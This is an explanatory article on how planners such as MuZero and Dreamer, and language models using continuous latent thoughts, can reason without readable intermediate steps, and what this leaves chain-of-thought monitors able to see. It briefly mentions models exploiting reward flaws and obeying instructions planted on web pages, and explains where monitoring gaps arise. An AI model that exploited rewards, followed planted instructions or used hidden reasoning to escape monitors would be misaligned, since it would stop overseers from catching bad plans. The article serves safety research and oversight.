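# Planning Without Decoded Predictions and Reasoning Without Words: MuZero and Latent Reasoning in Language Models Compared

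## What can an overseer read in a planner's rollout or a model's chain of thought?

Many AI systems work through intermediate steps before they act or answer. A planning agent, such as a program that plays chess or controls a robot arm, predicts the results of several possible actions and chooses the action with the best one. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, often writes out its reasoning before it replies. If these steps are readable, an overseer, meaning any person or program that checks them for bad plans, has a chance to notice one before the system carries it out.

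Neither kind of system needs readable steps to work. MuZero, a program that DeepMind published in 2019, matched the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi while planning in lists of numbers that it never turned back into board positions. More recently, researchers have built language models that do some of their reasoning in lists of numbers instead of words. Long stretches of such reasoning are informally called "neuralese". In September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model in a way that could make its reasoning harder to monitor (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). OpenAI's chief scientist disputed that this was cause for alarm.

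### What a planner's rollout contains

Suppose a robot has to push a box to a mark on a warehouse floor, and a person is standing near the mark. The robot's software plans the push with a world model, a learned component that predicts what follows from an action. Camera images are large, so most world models first use a network called an encoder to compress each image into a latent state. A latent state is a vector (a list of numbers) that carries information forward inside the network and has no built-in human-readable meaning. A decoder turns a latent state into something people can read, such as an image, a board position or text.

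To plan, the software starts from the current state, picks a possible action, predicts the next state, and repeats this from the predicted state for some number of steps. A rollout is one such sequence of imagined actions and predicted states. Researchers use "imagined" to mean only that the actions take place inside the world model. Commonly, the software scores each rollout by how well it serves the task, and the robot carries out the first action of the best one, then plans again.

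An overseer hopes to learn the predicted consequence from a rollout, such as where the box will end up and whether it will hit the person's shins on the way. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) further trained Google DeepMind's video model Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would record. They put hazards into the opening image and let the robot's policy (the network that maps observations to actions) act inside the predicted video. After the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!" the video showed the gripper reaching for the block and touching a human hand. After "close the laptop" it showed the robot shutting the lid without first moving a pair of scissors out of the way. The team restaged these scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour.

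The clips are only eight seconds long, people had to score them by eye, and objects sometimes appear from nowhere while the gripper is touching something else. The video model was also a separate tool for evaluating the policy, which never uses it to choose an action. The clips therefore predict what the robot would do, but they don't show any predictions made by the robot itself.

Even when rollouts are readable, there can be too many for a person to read. The agent in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) samples 128 random trajectories of 100 steps each whenever it plans. Rendering them all would produce 12,800 predicted states for one planning iteration. An overseer would have to view only the plan that the agent is about to execute, or have another program review the rollouts.

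### What a chain of thought contains

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector for every token so far and computes a new vector for each. The model uses the output of the top layer to pick the next token, adds it to the text, and runs the stack again. The number of layers is fixed, which limits how many computations the model can do in sequence before it produces a token, and a hard problem needs more. The model gets around this limit by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back as input. The text it writes as working before it answers or acts is its chain of thought.

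If a language model controlled the robot, its chain of thought might include a line about the person being too close to the box, or about the order to hurry outweighing that. The overseer reads for the considerations that lead to the action, whereas a rollout would show only the outcome. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual set-up, in which an automated monitor reads the chain of thought along with other relevant information and flags suspicious interactions. Developers can then block the response, substitute a safer action or look more closely. Models that exploit a flaw in their reward, or obey instructions planted on a web page, often write this outright. One example from the paper is "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

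How much an overseer can conclude from a chain of thought depends on why the model wrote it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish necessity from propensity. On some tasks, a model cannot reach the answer without written working, so part of the computation must appear in the text. On easier tasks, a model may write out working only because it tends to, while the computation that determines the answer happens in its layers, so harmless-looking text is weak evidence that the computation is harmless. They add that even on hard tasks the incriminating part may not appear in the text. Faithfulness is how far the written reasoning reflects what produced the behaviour. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a property of interest, such as cheating, from what the model exposes. A chain of thought can leave out much of the computation, and so not be very faithful, but still mention the cheating.

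Predicted images are easier to check than written reasoning. After a robot pushes a box, anyone can compare the predicted frame with the real one. There is no such record of why a language model chose an answer, so researchers test its chain of thought indirectly, for instance by altering the text and checking whether the answer changes.

### Three arrangements

Planners and language models can both be sorted by whether altering their readable output in the middle of a run can change the rest of the run. If it can, the system computes its next step from that output; otherwise, the output is only for display. Some systems have no readable output to alter. The names below for these arrangements are not standard terms in either field.

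In a readable bottleneck, the next step of computation must pass through output that people can read. DIAMOND, the agent in *Diffusion for World Modeling* by Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024), learns Atari games inside a world model that generates whole video frames. The model predicts each frame from the frames and actions before it,

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}, a_{\le t}),$$

and as a rollout proceeds, those earlier frames are increasingly its own predictions. Paint the ball out of all of them in a game of Breakout and the world model has nothing left from which to predict where the ball goes. Alonso and colleagues count working in images as a benefit because it gives greater insight into the behaviour of the world model and the agent. The policy does keep a memory of its own in a recurrent network, so the frames are a bottleneck for the predicted world and not for everything the agent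 computes.

The robot in *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion* (2016) chose its pushes using predicted camera images, but only over short horizons. In the fuller system described in *Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2018), a user can mark a point on an object and a place where it should go, and the planner looks for the actions that bring the point closest to its goal in the predicted frames. If the object is the box, a person in its path doesn't affect the score, which measures only the distance between the marked point and its goal. But if the video model has learned to draw people, the predicted frames could show the collision, and the overseer could stop the push.

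Some information can bypass this bottleneck. The network of Ebert and colleagues passes a hidden state from step to step alongside the frames, and this state can carry information that the frames don't show. Information can bypass a written chain of thought in a comparable way, since later tokens in a transformer draw directly on vectors that the layers computed for earlier tokens. Korbak and colleagues claim only that the text is the sole route from later layers back to earlier ones. Only long serial chains of reasoning therefore have to pass through the text.

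A side decoder displays a latent state while the computation continues from the latent state itself. The standard example is Dreamer, a family of agents that began with *Dream to Control* by Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019). Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022), in *DayDreamer*, ran Dreamer on four real robots, including a four-legged one that learned to walk in about an hour. Its world model has four parts:

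$$\text{encoder: } \mathrm{enc}(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, x_t) \qquad \text{dynamics: } \mathrm{dyn}(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

$$\text{decoder: } \mathrm{dec}(s_t) \approx x_t \qquad \text{reward: } \mathrm{rew}(s_{t+1}) \approx r_t$$

Here $x_t$ is what the sensors record at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $s_t$ is the latent state and $r_t$ is the reward, a number that measures success at the task. While the robot gathers experience, the encoder uses each new image to update the state. A rollout has no new images, so the dynamics network computes each state from only the previous state and action, not from the decoder's picture. According to Wu and colleagues, the decoder provides a rich training signal by reconstructing the sensor data, and it lets people inspect the predictions. The agent does not need the decoder while learning behaviour from rollouts.

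Predicting future states without rendering them as images saves a great deal of computing. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), on the second version of Dreamer, reports 2,500 simultaneous rollouts on a single graphics processor. Researchers can still render the states when they want to inspect them. Hafner and colleagues gave the model five images, had it predict the next 45 steps from the actions alone, and rendered the predicted states as images. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) shows the same exercise in Minecraft.

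In the box example, Dreamer trains its policy on rollouts in advance, and the policy then acts without a new one. An overseer can still start the world model from the present state, let the policy act inside it, and render the result. If the render shows the box against the person's leg, the overseer has good reason to stop the robot. An empty floor is weaker evidence that the robot can safely continue. The latent state may have lost the person, since compression can drop small details that matter. Alonso and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian in the distance. The decoder may also render the scene badly even if the state includes the person, and the world model's predictions can be wrong. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), on Dreamer 4, reports a short memory and imprecise predictions of the player's inventory in Minecraft.

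*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman et al., 2026) uses a side decoder for safety. Its method, DROPJ, learns a world model of a car-racing game from recordings of past drives. A person drives inside the model, where crashes do no harm, and watches decoded frames while the simulation runs on latent states. The person then compares pairs of decoded clips, picks the better clip in each pair and gives a reason, for example that the other car drove onto the grass. A reward model learns from these judgements, and the deployed agent uses it to plan. In tests with real users, reasons about safety could make the deployed agent significantly safer, but sometimes reduced its performance.

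MuZero has no decoder. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained it to predict the reward, the value (the total reward still to come) and the policy. The latent state did not have to retain enough information to reconstruct the observation, or match the true state of the environment. A robot of this type beside the box would give its overseer a list of possible pushes with numbers for each. If the designers had left injuries out of the reward, the numbers would not reflect them, and the overseer would have no picture in which to notice the omission.

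Several later planners also work without decoding. *TD-MPC2* (2023) describes one for continuous control, and *ActField* (2026) describes the same kind of rollout for a family of visual world models. The robot in *RoboJEPA* (2026) scores action sequences by how close the predicted features come to those of a goal image, so a person can look at the goal but not at the predicted path towards it. Speed is a large part of the appeal of planning without decoding. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot planner introduced in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), takes about 16 seconds per action, while planning by generating pixels takes about four minutes.

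The language-model counterpart to MuZero's undecoded rollout is continuous thought, a hidden vector that the model takes as its next input in place of a word. A robot controlled by such a model might output "push" after many steps that were never put into words. Recurrent depth is a milder change, in which a model runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. The model does more computation between tokens, but it must still write each token before moving to the next. A side decoder for a language model would translate hidden vectors into text while the model kept reasoning from the vectors.

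| Arrangement | The next step starts from | Planning agents | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable bottleneck | The readable output | DIAMOND; the video predictor of Ebert and colleagues, with a hidden state alongside | Written chain of thought, with vectors from earlier tokens alongside |
| Side decoder | The latent state, with a display attached | Dreamer; DROPJ | Latent reasoning plus a translator into text |
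| No decoder | The latent state, with no display | MuZero; TD-MPC2 | Plain continuous thought |

Putting planners and language models in the same rows is an inference from how each computes its next step, and it does not show that they carry the same risks. A system can also change rows. Hafner and colleagues describe a way to train Dreamer's latent states with a different objective instead of the decoder. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, added a decoder to MuZero and found no significant overall effect on its play. Designers of planners have been choosing between readable and unreadable steps for years, and developers of language models now face a similar choice. What did each move away from readable steps gain in capability, what did the overseer lose, and is the planners' case evidence about language models at all?

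## How does MuZero plan without predicting what it will see?

A chess program can look several moves ahead only if it can work out what each move leads to. AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, does this with a simulator that contains the rules of the game. Nobody has a complete set of rules for a warehouse floor, so the box-pushing robot would have to learn from experience what its actions lead to. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero to learn only the consequences that matter for choosing an action.

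### Three learned functions

MuZero uses three neural networks, trained together. In the formulas below, $\theta$ stands for the weights of all three, a subscript $t$ counts real moves, and a superscript $k$ counts imagined steps from the present.

The representation function turns the observations so far into a latent state:

$$s^0 = h_\theta(o_1,\dots,o_t)$$

In Go the input covers the last eight board positions, in chess the last 100, and in Atari games the last 32 frames and the actions that led to them.

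The dynamics function takes a latent state and an imagined action, and computes a reward and the next latent state:

$$r^k, s^k = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k)$$

To look further ahead, MuZero applies this function again to its own output, without a new observation. The function gives one next state for each action, even when the real outcome depends on chance.

The prediction function computes a policy and a value from a latent state:

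$$\mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f_\theta(s^k)$$

The policy $\mathbf{p}^k$ gives each action a probability, a first guess at which actions are good. The value $v^k$ estimates the total reward still to come.

In Atari games, each latent state is a 6 × 6 grid with 256 numbers in every cell, or 9,216 numbers, which the representation function computes from an input of about 1.2 million. In Go, the grid matches the board, with 256 numbers for each of its 361 points. That is ample room to record where the stones are. People can't read the latent states because of how MuZero is trained, not because the states are too small.

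### The training loss

MuZero learns from records of its own play. A record contains the observations, the actions MuZero took, the rewards it received and the results of its search at every move. Training picks a moment in a record, computes $s^0$ from the observations up to that moment, and then feeds the dynamics function the next five actions that MuZero actually took. At each step it compares MuZero's predictions with the record. The loss is the number that training tries to reduce:

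$$l_t(\theta) = \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{5} l^r(u_{t+k}, r_t^k)}_{\text{reward}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k=0}^{5} l^v(z_{t+k}, v_t^k)}_{\text{value}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k=0}^{5} l^p(\pi_{t+k}, \mathbf{p}_t^k)}_{\text{policy}} + \underbrace{c\lVert\theta\rVert^2}_{\text{weights}}$$

- The reward term $l^r$ measures the gap between the predicted reward $r$ and the reward $u$ that MuZero received. It applies only from the first imagined action onwards, and the board games omit it because they give no reward before the end.
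- The value term $l^v$ measures the gap between the predicted value $v$ and a target $z$. In board games the target is the final result: −1, 0 or +1. In Atari games it is the sum of the next ten rewards plus the search's own estimate of what comes after them. A discount $\gamma$ of 0.997 per step makes later rewards count slightly less.
- The policy term $l^p$ measures the gap between the predicted policy $\mathbf{p}$ and the search policy $\pi$, which is the share of its simulations that the search spent on each action.
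- The last term penalises large weights, a standard precaution against fitting the training data too closely.

The record also contains the next five screens, but no term in MuZero's loss compares the model's output with them, whereas Dreamer's training makes that comparison through its decoder. In Go, the only training target that doesn't come from MuZero's own search is who won the game.

The loss also has no term to make an imagined state match the state that MuZero would compute from the real observation at that point. For *Visualizing MuZero Models*, De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained small MuZero agents, with latent states of only four numbers, on a standard task in which a car has to climb out of a valley. They then computed the latent states for a recorded drive twice, first by encoding every observation, and then by encoding only the first observation and applying the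 dynamics function from there. The two series of states ran through different regions of the latent space. The team saw this repeatedly, in different experiments, and proposed an extra loss term to pull the two series together. Guei and colleagues used a term of this kind for their Atari agents, along with the decoder they added to MuZero. A way of interpreting the states that MuZero computes from real observations therefore may not work for the imagined ones.

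### One search, step by step

MuZero chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that grows a tree of possible actions and runs more simulations on promising branches. The term "Monte Carlo" comes from older Go programs, which judged a position by playing random moves to the end of the game, whereas MuZero uses its predicted value. Each node is a latent state, and each branch is an action. The tree begins with a single node, the state $s^0$ for the present situation. MuZero runs 800 simulations for each move in board games, or 50 in Atari games, and each simulation can add one node.

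**Selection.** A simulation starts at the root. At every node it follows the action with the highest score. Schrittwieser (2020), in *MuZero Intuition*, writes the score as

$$U(s,a) = \underbrace{r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')}_{Q(s,a)} \;+\; c(s,a)\; p(s,a)$$

Here $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to, and $v(s')$ is the average of the estimates that the search has gathered for it so far. The factor $c$ depends on $N$, the number of times the search has tried each action from that node:

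$$c(s,a) = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}\left(c_1 + \log\frac{\sum_b N(s,b) + c_2 + 1}{c_2}\right)$$

The constants are $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19{,}652$. Even after 800 visits the logarithm adds only about 0.04, so the bracket stays close to 1.25. $Q$ favours actions that have turned out well in the search so far. The product $c \cdot p$ favours actions that the policy network rates highly, and it shrinks as the search visits an action more often. Rewards differ hugely in scale between Atari games, so MuZero first rescales $Q$ to between 0 and 1, using the smallest and largest values in the tree.

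**Expansion.** The simulation eventually selects an action the search has not yet tried from that node. MuZero then runs the dynamics function once to get a reward and a new latent state, and the prediction function once to get that state's policy and value. It stores all four in the tree.

**Backup.** MuZero then works back up the path from the new state. For each action, it adds the discounted rewards from that action onwards to the discounted value estimate of the new state, and includes the total in the action's average $Q$. It also raises the action's visit count by one.

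**Choice of action.** After the last simulation, MuZero turns the visit counts at the root into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/T}}$$

When the temperature $T$ is 1, the probability of choosing an action equals that action's share of the visits. Lower temperatures make the most visited action more likely. MuZero takes the chosen action, observes the actual result, and starts a new search from that observation.

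### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the robot has to push its box left or right around a pillar. It earns a reward of 1 when the box reaches the mark and 0 otherwise. The discount $\gamma$ is 1, so rewards are not discounted, and the search runs for five simulations. The policy network starts by giving left a probability of 0.6 and right 0.4. The search treats an untried action as having $Q = 0$ and breaks ties in favor of the action with the higher probability.

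| Simulation | Score of left | Score of right | Path followed | Reward and value at the new node | $Q$ at the root afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | left | 0 and 0.4 | left 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.775 | 0.500 | left, left | 0 and 0 | left 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.554 | 0.707 | right | 0 and 0.8 | right 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.633 | 1.233 | right, left | 0 and 0.1 | right 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 0.783 | right, right | 1 and 0 | right 0.63 |

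In simulation 2, left's score is its $Q$ of 0.4 plus an exploration term, or $0.4 + 1.25 \times 0.6 \times \sqrt{1}/2 = 0.775$. Right has no visits, and its score is $1.25 \times 0.4 \times \sqrt{1}/1 = 0.5$. The search goes left again and reaches a state with a value of 0. This lowers left's average from 0.4 to 0.2, so right has the higher score in the next comparison.

In simulation 5, the search must choose a second action after the first push to the right. The policy network gives left 0.55 and right 0.45 at that node. Left has already had one visit, which returned only 0.1, so its score is $0.1 + 1.25 \times 0.55 \times 1/2 = 0.444$. Right has a higher score of $1.25 \times 0.45 = 0.563$, so the search chooses right and reaches the reward.

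The search ends with three visits to right and two to left. At a temperature of 1, the robot pushes right with a probability of 60%. At 0.25, the lowest temperature in MuZero's Atari training, the probability rises to $3^4/(3^4+2^4)$, or about 84%. The search has reversed the policy network's initial preference, which gave left 60%. The visit shares, 60% for right and 40% for left, become the target in the policy term of the loss, so the next round of training raises the probability the network gives to right.

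Someone who reads the log of this search can tell that two pushes to the right should put the box on the mark, because they know what a reward of 1 means, but not what lies along the way. After the first push, the tree holds a latent state with a value of 0.8, and the log would reflect a person standing beside the pillar only if their presence changed one of the numbers.

### Value equivalence

A model can be good enough for planning and still lose the person beside the pillar. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out the theory behind this. It starts from a calculation called the Bellman operator. Take any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. For a policy $\pi$, the operator looks one step ahead:

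$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi,\; S'\sim p}\big[\, r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,\big]$$

This is the same sum of reward and discounted value as $Q$ in MuZero's search, averaged over the actions that the policy might take and the states $S'$ that might follow. Replace the real environment with a learned model, and the same calculation gives $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi[v]$. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if

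$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad\text{for all } \pi\in\Pi \text{ and all } v\in\mathcal{V}.$$

A planner that uses only those policies and functions gets the same numbers from the model as from the environment, so it plans equally well with either, even if the model is wrong about everything else.

Suppose the box is one push away from the mark in two different rooms. In one room the floor is clear. In the other, pushing the box onto the mark will crush somebody's foot. The robot can push or wait, the reward is again 1 for a box on the mark, and the discount is now 0.9 per step. In both rooms, pushing at once gives a return of 1, waiting one step and then pushing gives 0.9, and waiting forever gives 0. Since every sequence of actions brings the same rewards in both rooms, MuZero can give them a single latent state without making any of its predictions worse, even though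 a person would say that the foot is the one difference that matters. Searches from that state will be identical, and so will the policy targets they produce.

Two situations can share a vector without making MuZero's predictions worse only if their policies and later rewards match, as well as their current values. If the best action were to push in one room and wait in the other, the prediction function couldn't produce both policies from one vector. If a crushed foot usually led someone to switch the robot off before its next job, the rewards would eventually differ, and training would favor different vectors for the two rooms.

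The choice of $\mathcal{V}$ determines which details a model can drop. If we add a function that equals 1 when somebody is hurt and 0 otherwise, looking one push ahead with it gives $1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1$ for the clear floor and $1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9$ for the foot. A model that merges the rooms gives the same number for both, so it is no longer value equivalent. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that fewer models qualify as the sets of policies and functions grow, until only a perfect model of the environment is left. MuZero's training covers a much narrower set, which they list as its values and the components of its policy.

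Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, study a looser condition that is closer to what MuZero learns. It requires only that the model give each policy the correct long-run value:

$$\tilde{v}_\pi = v_\pi \quad\text{for all } \pi\in\Pi$$

Many different models can satisfy this even when $\Pi$ contains every possible policy, and a policy that is optimal in any of them is also optimal in the real environment. The paper also considers environments whose state splits into two parts, $x$ and $y$, where the values of the policies under consideration depend only on $x$. A model can then give $y$ any behaviour. The paper's example of $y$ is the background of an image, and in the box example $y$ is the foot. The paper also shows that, under mild assumptions, reducing MuZero's loss reduces an upper bound on the model's error by this standard.

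These results establish what a model may discard, but a trained network may still keep some of it. In their valley exercise, de Vries and colleagues found that the latent states largely preserved the car's position and speed, although no loss term required this. The network had stretched and folded the layout so that states with similar values lay close together. But position and speed determine whether the car gets out of the valley, so the exercise had no irrelevant detail for MuZero to drop and can't show whether the latent states would preserve information about the foot.

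Penalizing injuries in the reward would help the robot more than it would help the overseer. With a penalty of 5 for a crushed foot, pushing would be worth 1 in one room and −4 in the other, so the two rooms could no longer share a latent state. But the overseer would still see only the number −4, not what had gone wrong.

### What an overseer can still read

MuZero's search keeps five things for every action at every node. For the robot's first push to the right, they are as follows.

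| Stored item | In the worked example | What an overseer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count $N$ | 3 of 5 | How much of the search went into this action |
| Average return $Q$ | 0.63 | How much reward the search predicts from it |
| Policy probability $P$ | 0.4 | How good it looked before the search |
| Predicted reward $R$ | 0 | What it earns immediately |
| Next latent state $S$ | A vector | Nothing, without further tools |

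The actions have ordinary names, so an overseer can also list every sequence the search tried. The list lacks only the predicted situations. Researchers have since trained decoders to render them, with results that vary by game.

In a board game, an overseer can partly make up for this by playing the listed moves on a real board. This shows the position the moves actually lead to, which may differ from the one MuZero's model represents. The line of play may also be illegal, because MuZero checks the rules only at the root, where it has a list of the legal moves. Deeper in the tree, nothing blocks an illegal move, although the network quickly learns to avoid moves that never occur in its training games. A simulation can also continue past the end of the game, where the network should keep predicting the same result.

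A robot's planned pushes are harder to check. Without a simulator, the overseer has to carry them out or run them through a different world model, such as the video model that Choromanski and colleagues used.

Engineers can still use the readable numbers as a warning. If every sequence that begins with a push to the left has a far lower value than the rest, something on that side reduces the reward, and they can investigate. This method catches only problems that affect the reward. It also can't distinguish a certain reward of 0.8 from an 80% chance of 1, because a value is an average over possible outcomes.

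### What AlphaZero's search shows and MuZero's doesn't

MuZero's dynamics function worked on latent states from the start, without a decoder, so its rollouts were never readable. We can speak of a loss of readability only when comparing MuZero with other planners, above all AlphaZero.

AlphaZero uses the real rules to determine the position after each move in the tree, the moves that are legal there, and whether the game has ended. Every node therefore corresponds to an exact board position that any chess player can set up and look at. By the test of the previous section, AlphaZero's tree is a readable bottleneck for the imagined game, because changing the position at a node changes everything below it. MuZero replaces all three uses of the rules with its learned model, so there is no longer a board at each node. No reasons for a move are lost, since AlphaZero's network also judges a position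 by producing only a value and a set of probabilities.

For Atari games, Schrittwieser and colleagues had no simulator-based predecessor to build on. The strongest earlier agents were model-free, meaning they learned which actions earn reward without a model to plan with. Those agents produced no rollouts, so an overseer learns more from MuZero's list of actions and predicted rewards. MuZero still shows an overseer less than SimPLe, an earlier Atari agent whose model predicted whole frames.

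A latent state can also carry earlier analysis, which a board position can't. AlphaZero passes only the position from one node to the next, so its network has to analyse each position afresh, whereas MuZero passes on a vector that its network has already processed. At Go, MuZero slightly outperformed AlphaZero with a smaller network at each node, 16 blocks of layers instead of 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that it may be storing the results of earlier computation in the tree and deepening its analysis with each imagined move, though they did not test this directly. If they are right, the latent states contain part of MuZero's analysis as well as its prediction, and even a decoder that reconstructed the board perfectly would omit that analysis.

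## How can a language model reason in vectors instead of words?

Even when a language model writes out its reasoning, it computes in vectors between one token and the next. Latent reasoning is multi-step reasoning done in vectors instead of written tokens. Researchers enable it by either changing what the model takes back as input or adding computation before it picks a token.

### How a written step reaches the next one

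Suppose a robot carries 3 boxes per trip and makes 4 trips in the morning and 2 in the afternoon. How many boxes does it carry? A model might write "4 + 2 = 6", then "6 × 3 = 18", and then give the answer. It could just as well begin with the morning's boxes, "4 × 3 = 12".

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, describe ordinary decoding with two equations, here in slightly simplified notation:

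$$h_t = \mathrm{Transformer}\big(e(x_1),\dots,e(x_t)\big) \qquad p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t)$$

The embedding $e(x)$ is the vector that represents token $x$ at the model's input. The layers turn the embeddings of the tokens so far into the last hidden state $h_t$, the top layer's output at the latest position. The matrix $W$ turns $h_t$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the model has just written "4" and gives "+" a probability of 0.6 and "×" a probability of 0.4. It samples one of them, perhaps "+", and appends its embedding to the input for the next pass.

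According to *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of latent reasoning in chess, decoding discards whatever else the hidden state represented, such as the fact that "+" and "×" were almost equally likely. This is true of the top layer's output, which the model uses only to pick the token. Later positions can still use the vectors from lower layers, but information from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only through the token.

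### How much a vector could carry

A rough calculation shows how narrow the route is. Take a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits:

$$\text{one token: } \log_2 100{,}000 \approx 17 \text{ bits} \qquad\qquad \text{one vector: } 4{,}096 \times 16 = 65{,}536 \text{ bits}$$

The vector can hold almost 4,000 times as many bits as a token. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison for other sizes and gives about 15 bits for a token and 40,960 for a vector.

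These figures measure storage, and a model can use only a small part of it. Many of the bits record differences too fine to change what the next layers compute. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, therefore replace the 16 bits with $B_{\text{eff}}$, the number of bits per dimension that the model can rely on. For $N$ written tokens from a vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$, and for $T$ latent steps of $g$ vectors with $d$ numbers each, the upper limits are

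$$\text{written: } N \log_2 |\mathcal{V}| \qquad\qquad \text{latent: } T\, g\, d\, B_{\text{eff}}$$

They add that the vectors may contain noise or spurious correlations. Written text also carries less information than it theoretically could, because grammar and meaning make many tokens predictable.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a language model can recover from one vector. They froze a model's weights, placed a single adjustable vector before a text, and tuned the vector until the model could reproduce the text from it. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, whose input vectors have 4,096 numbers, reproduced passages of up to 1,568 tokens almost perfectly. For passages from books, the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text by about 4,900 bits on average, or 7% of the vector's 65,536 bits of storage.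 For the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the reduction was about 2,100 bits out of 32,768.

Even 4,900 bits is nearly 300 times what a token can carry. But Kuratov and colleagues tuned each vector separately for its text, and a reasoning model has to compute its vectors as it goes. They report that when a network does the compressing, one vector can usually replace only about ten tokens without loss. A vector computed from the question alone can carry forward the results of earlier work so that later passes don't have to repeat it, but it can't add any facts to the question.

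### Two places for the loop

A language model can reason in vectors by feeding them back to itself, either across positions or within one position. Continuous thoughts are fed back across positions. Each takes the place of a token in the sequence, and a series of them can replace the written chain of thought. Recurrent depth feeds vectors back within one position and keeps the written chain of thought.

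Zhu and colleagues divide the field differently. They group feedback across positions with looped layers because both deepen the computation by reusing layers. They contrast this group with models that carry a compressed memory along a long text. Where the loop runs matters more to an overseer, because it determines whether the model still writes steps that the overseer can read.

### Replacing written steps with continuous thoughts

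Hao and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built the best-known loop across positions. They call it Coconut, short for "Chain of Continuous Thought". A marker after the question switches the model into latent mode. From then on, the model skips the softmax and the choice of a token, and takes its last hidden state as the next input. If latent mode begins at position $i$, the input at a later position $t$ is

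$$E_t = \big[e(x_1),\dots,e(x_i),\; h_i,\; h_{i+1},\dots,h_{t-1}\big]$$

Each $h$ in this list is a continuous thought. A second marker returns the model to ordinary text, where it writes the answer. Hao and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide when to stop, but a fixed number of thoughts worked about as well, so they mostly used that.

An ordinary model has never received its own hidden states as input, so it has to learn to use them. Coconut's training starts from written solutions and removes them step by step. For grade-school maths problems, Hao and colleagues used two continuous thoughts for each written step. With the box problem, training would go like this:

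| Stage | After the question, the model gets | Text that the training loss covers |
|---|---|---|
| Start | No continuous thoughts | "4 + 2 = 6", "6 × 3 = 18", the answer |
| 1 | Two continuous thoughts | "6 × 3 = 18", the answer |
| 2 | Four continuous thoughts | The answer |

The loss is computed only on the text that follows the thoughts. In stage 1, that text is "6 × 3 = 18" and the answer, which the model predicts after its two thoughts. Hao and colleagues stress that this trains the thoughts to help predict what comes next, not to compress the sentence they replaced. The two thoughts may contain the number 6, since the next step uses it, but the training doesn't require them to represent the full equation "4 + 2 = 6".

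Training can still improve the thoughts, because backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to change each weight, traces the computation backwards from the loss through the passes that produced them. This works because the thoughts are vectors, so a small change in one pass makes a small change in the next. Backpropagation can't pass directly through a sampled token, because the choice jumps from one word to another. Training on vector thoughts is slower, though. A model can train on all the tokens of a written solution in a single pass if the solution is known in advance, but with $n$ thoughts it must make $n+1$ passes one after another, since each thought depends on the one before.

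The written solutions are essential for training. Hao and colleagues also trained a model directly in the final stage, with only questions and answers, and it did no better than a model without any reasoning steps. Chen and colleagues found the same with GPT-2, the small OpenAI model that Hao and colleagues used, and looked for the cause. The first of six latent steps received most of the training signal, and the later steps received too little to learn much. The vectors also drifted away from the region occupied by the vectors of written reasoning. Removing the text in stages avoids this, because the newest thoughts always have a written step soon after them to help predict.

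### Matching a teacher at one colon

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) drop the stages in *CODI* because they suspect that a model trained in stages forgets what it learned earlier, and that errors in one stage spread to the next. CODI also feeds the last hidden state back, after passing it through a small two-layer network, but trains the model on two tasks at once. As the teacher, the model reads the question and a written solution and learns to predict the solution and the answer. As the student, the same model with the same weights reads only the question, produces six continuous thoughts, and then predicts the answer.

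The two tasks meet at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:". By then, the teacher's vectors reflect the written steps it has read. CODI trains the student to have the same vectors at the colon, in every layer:

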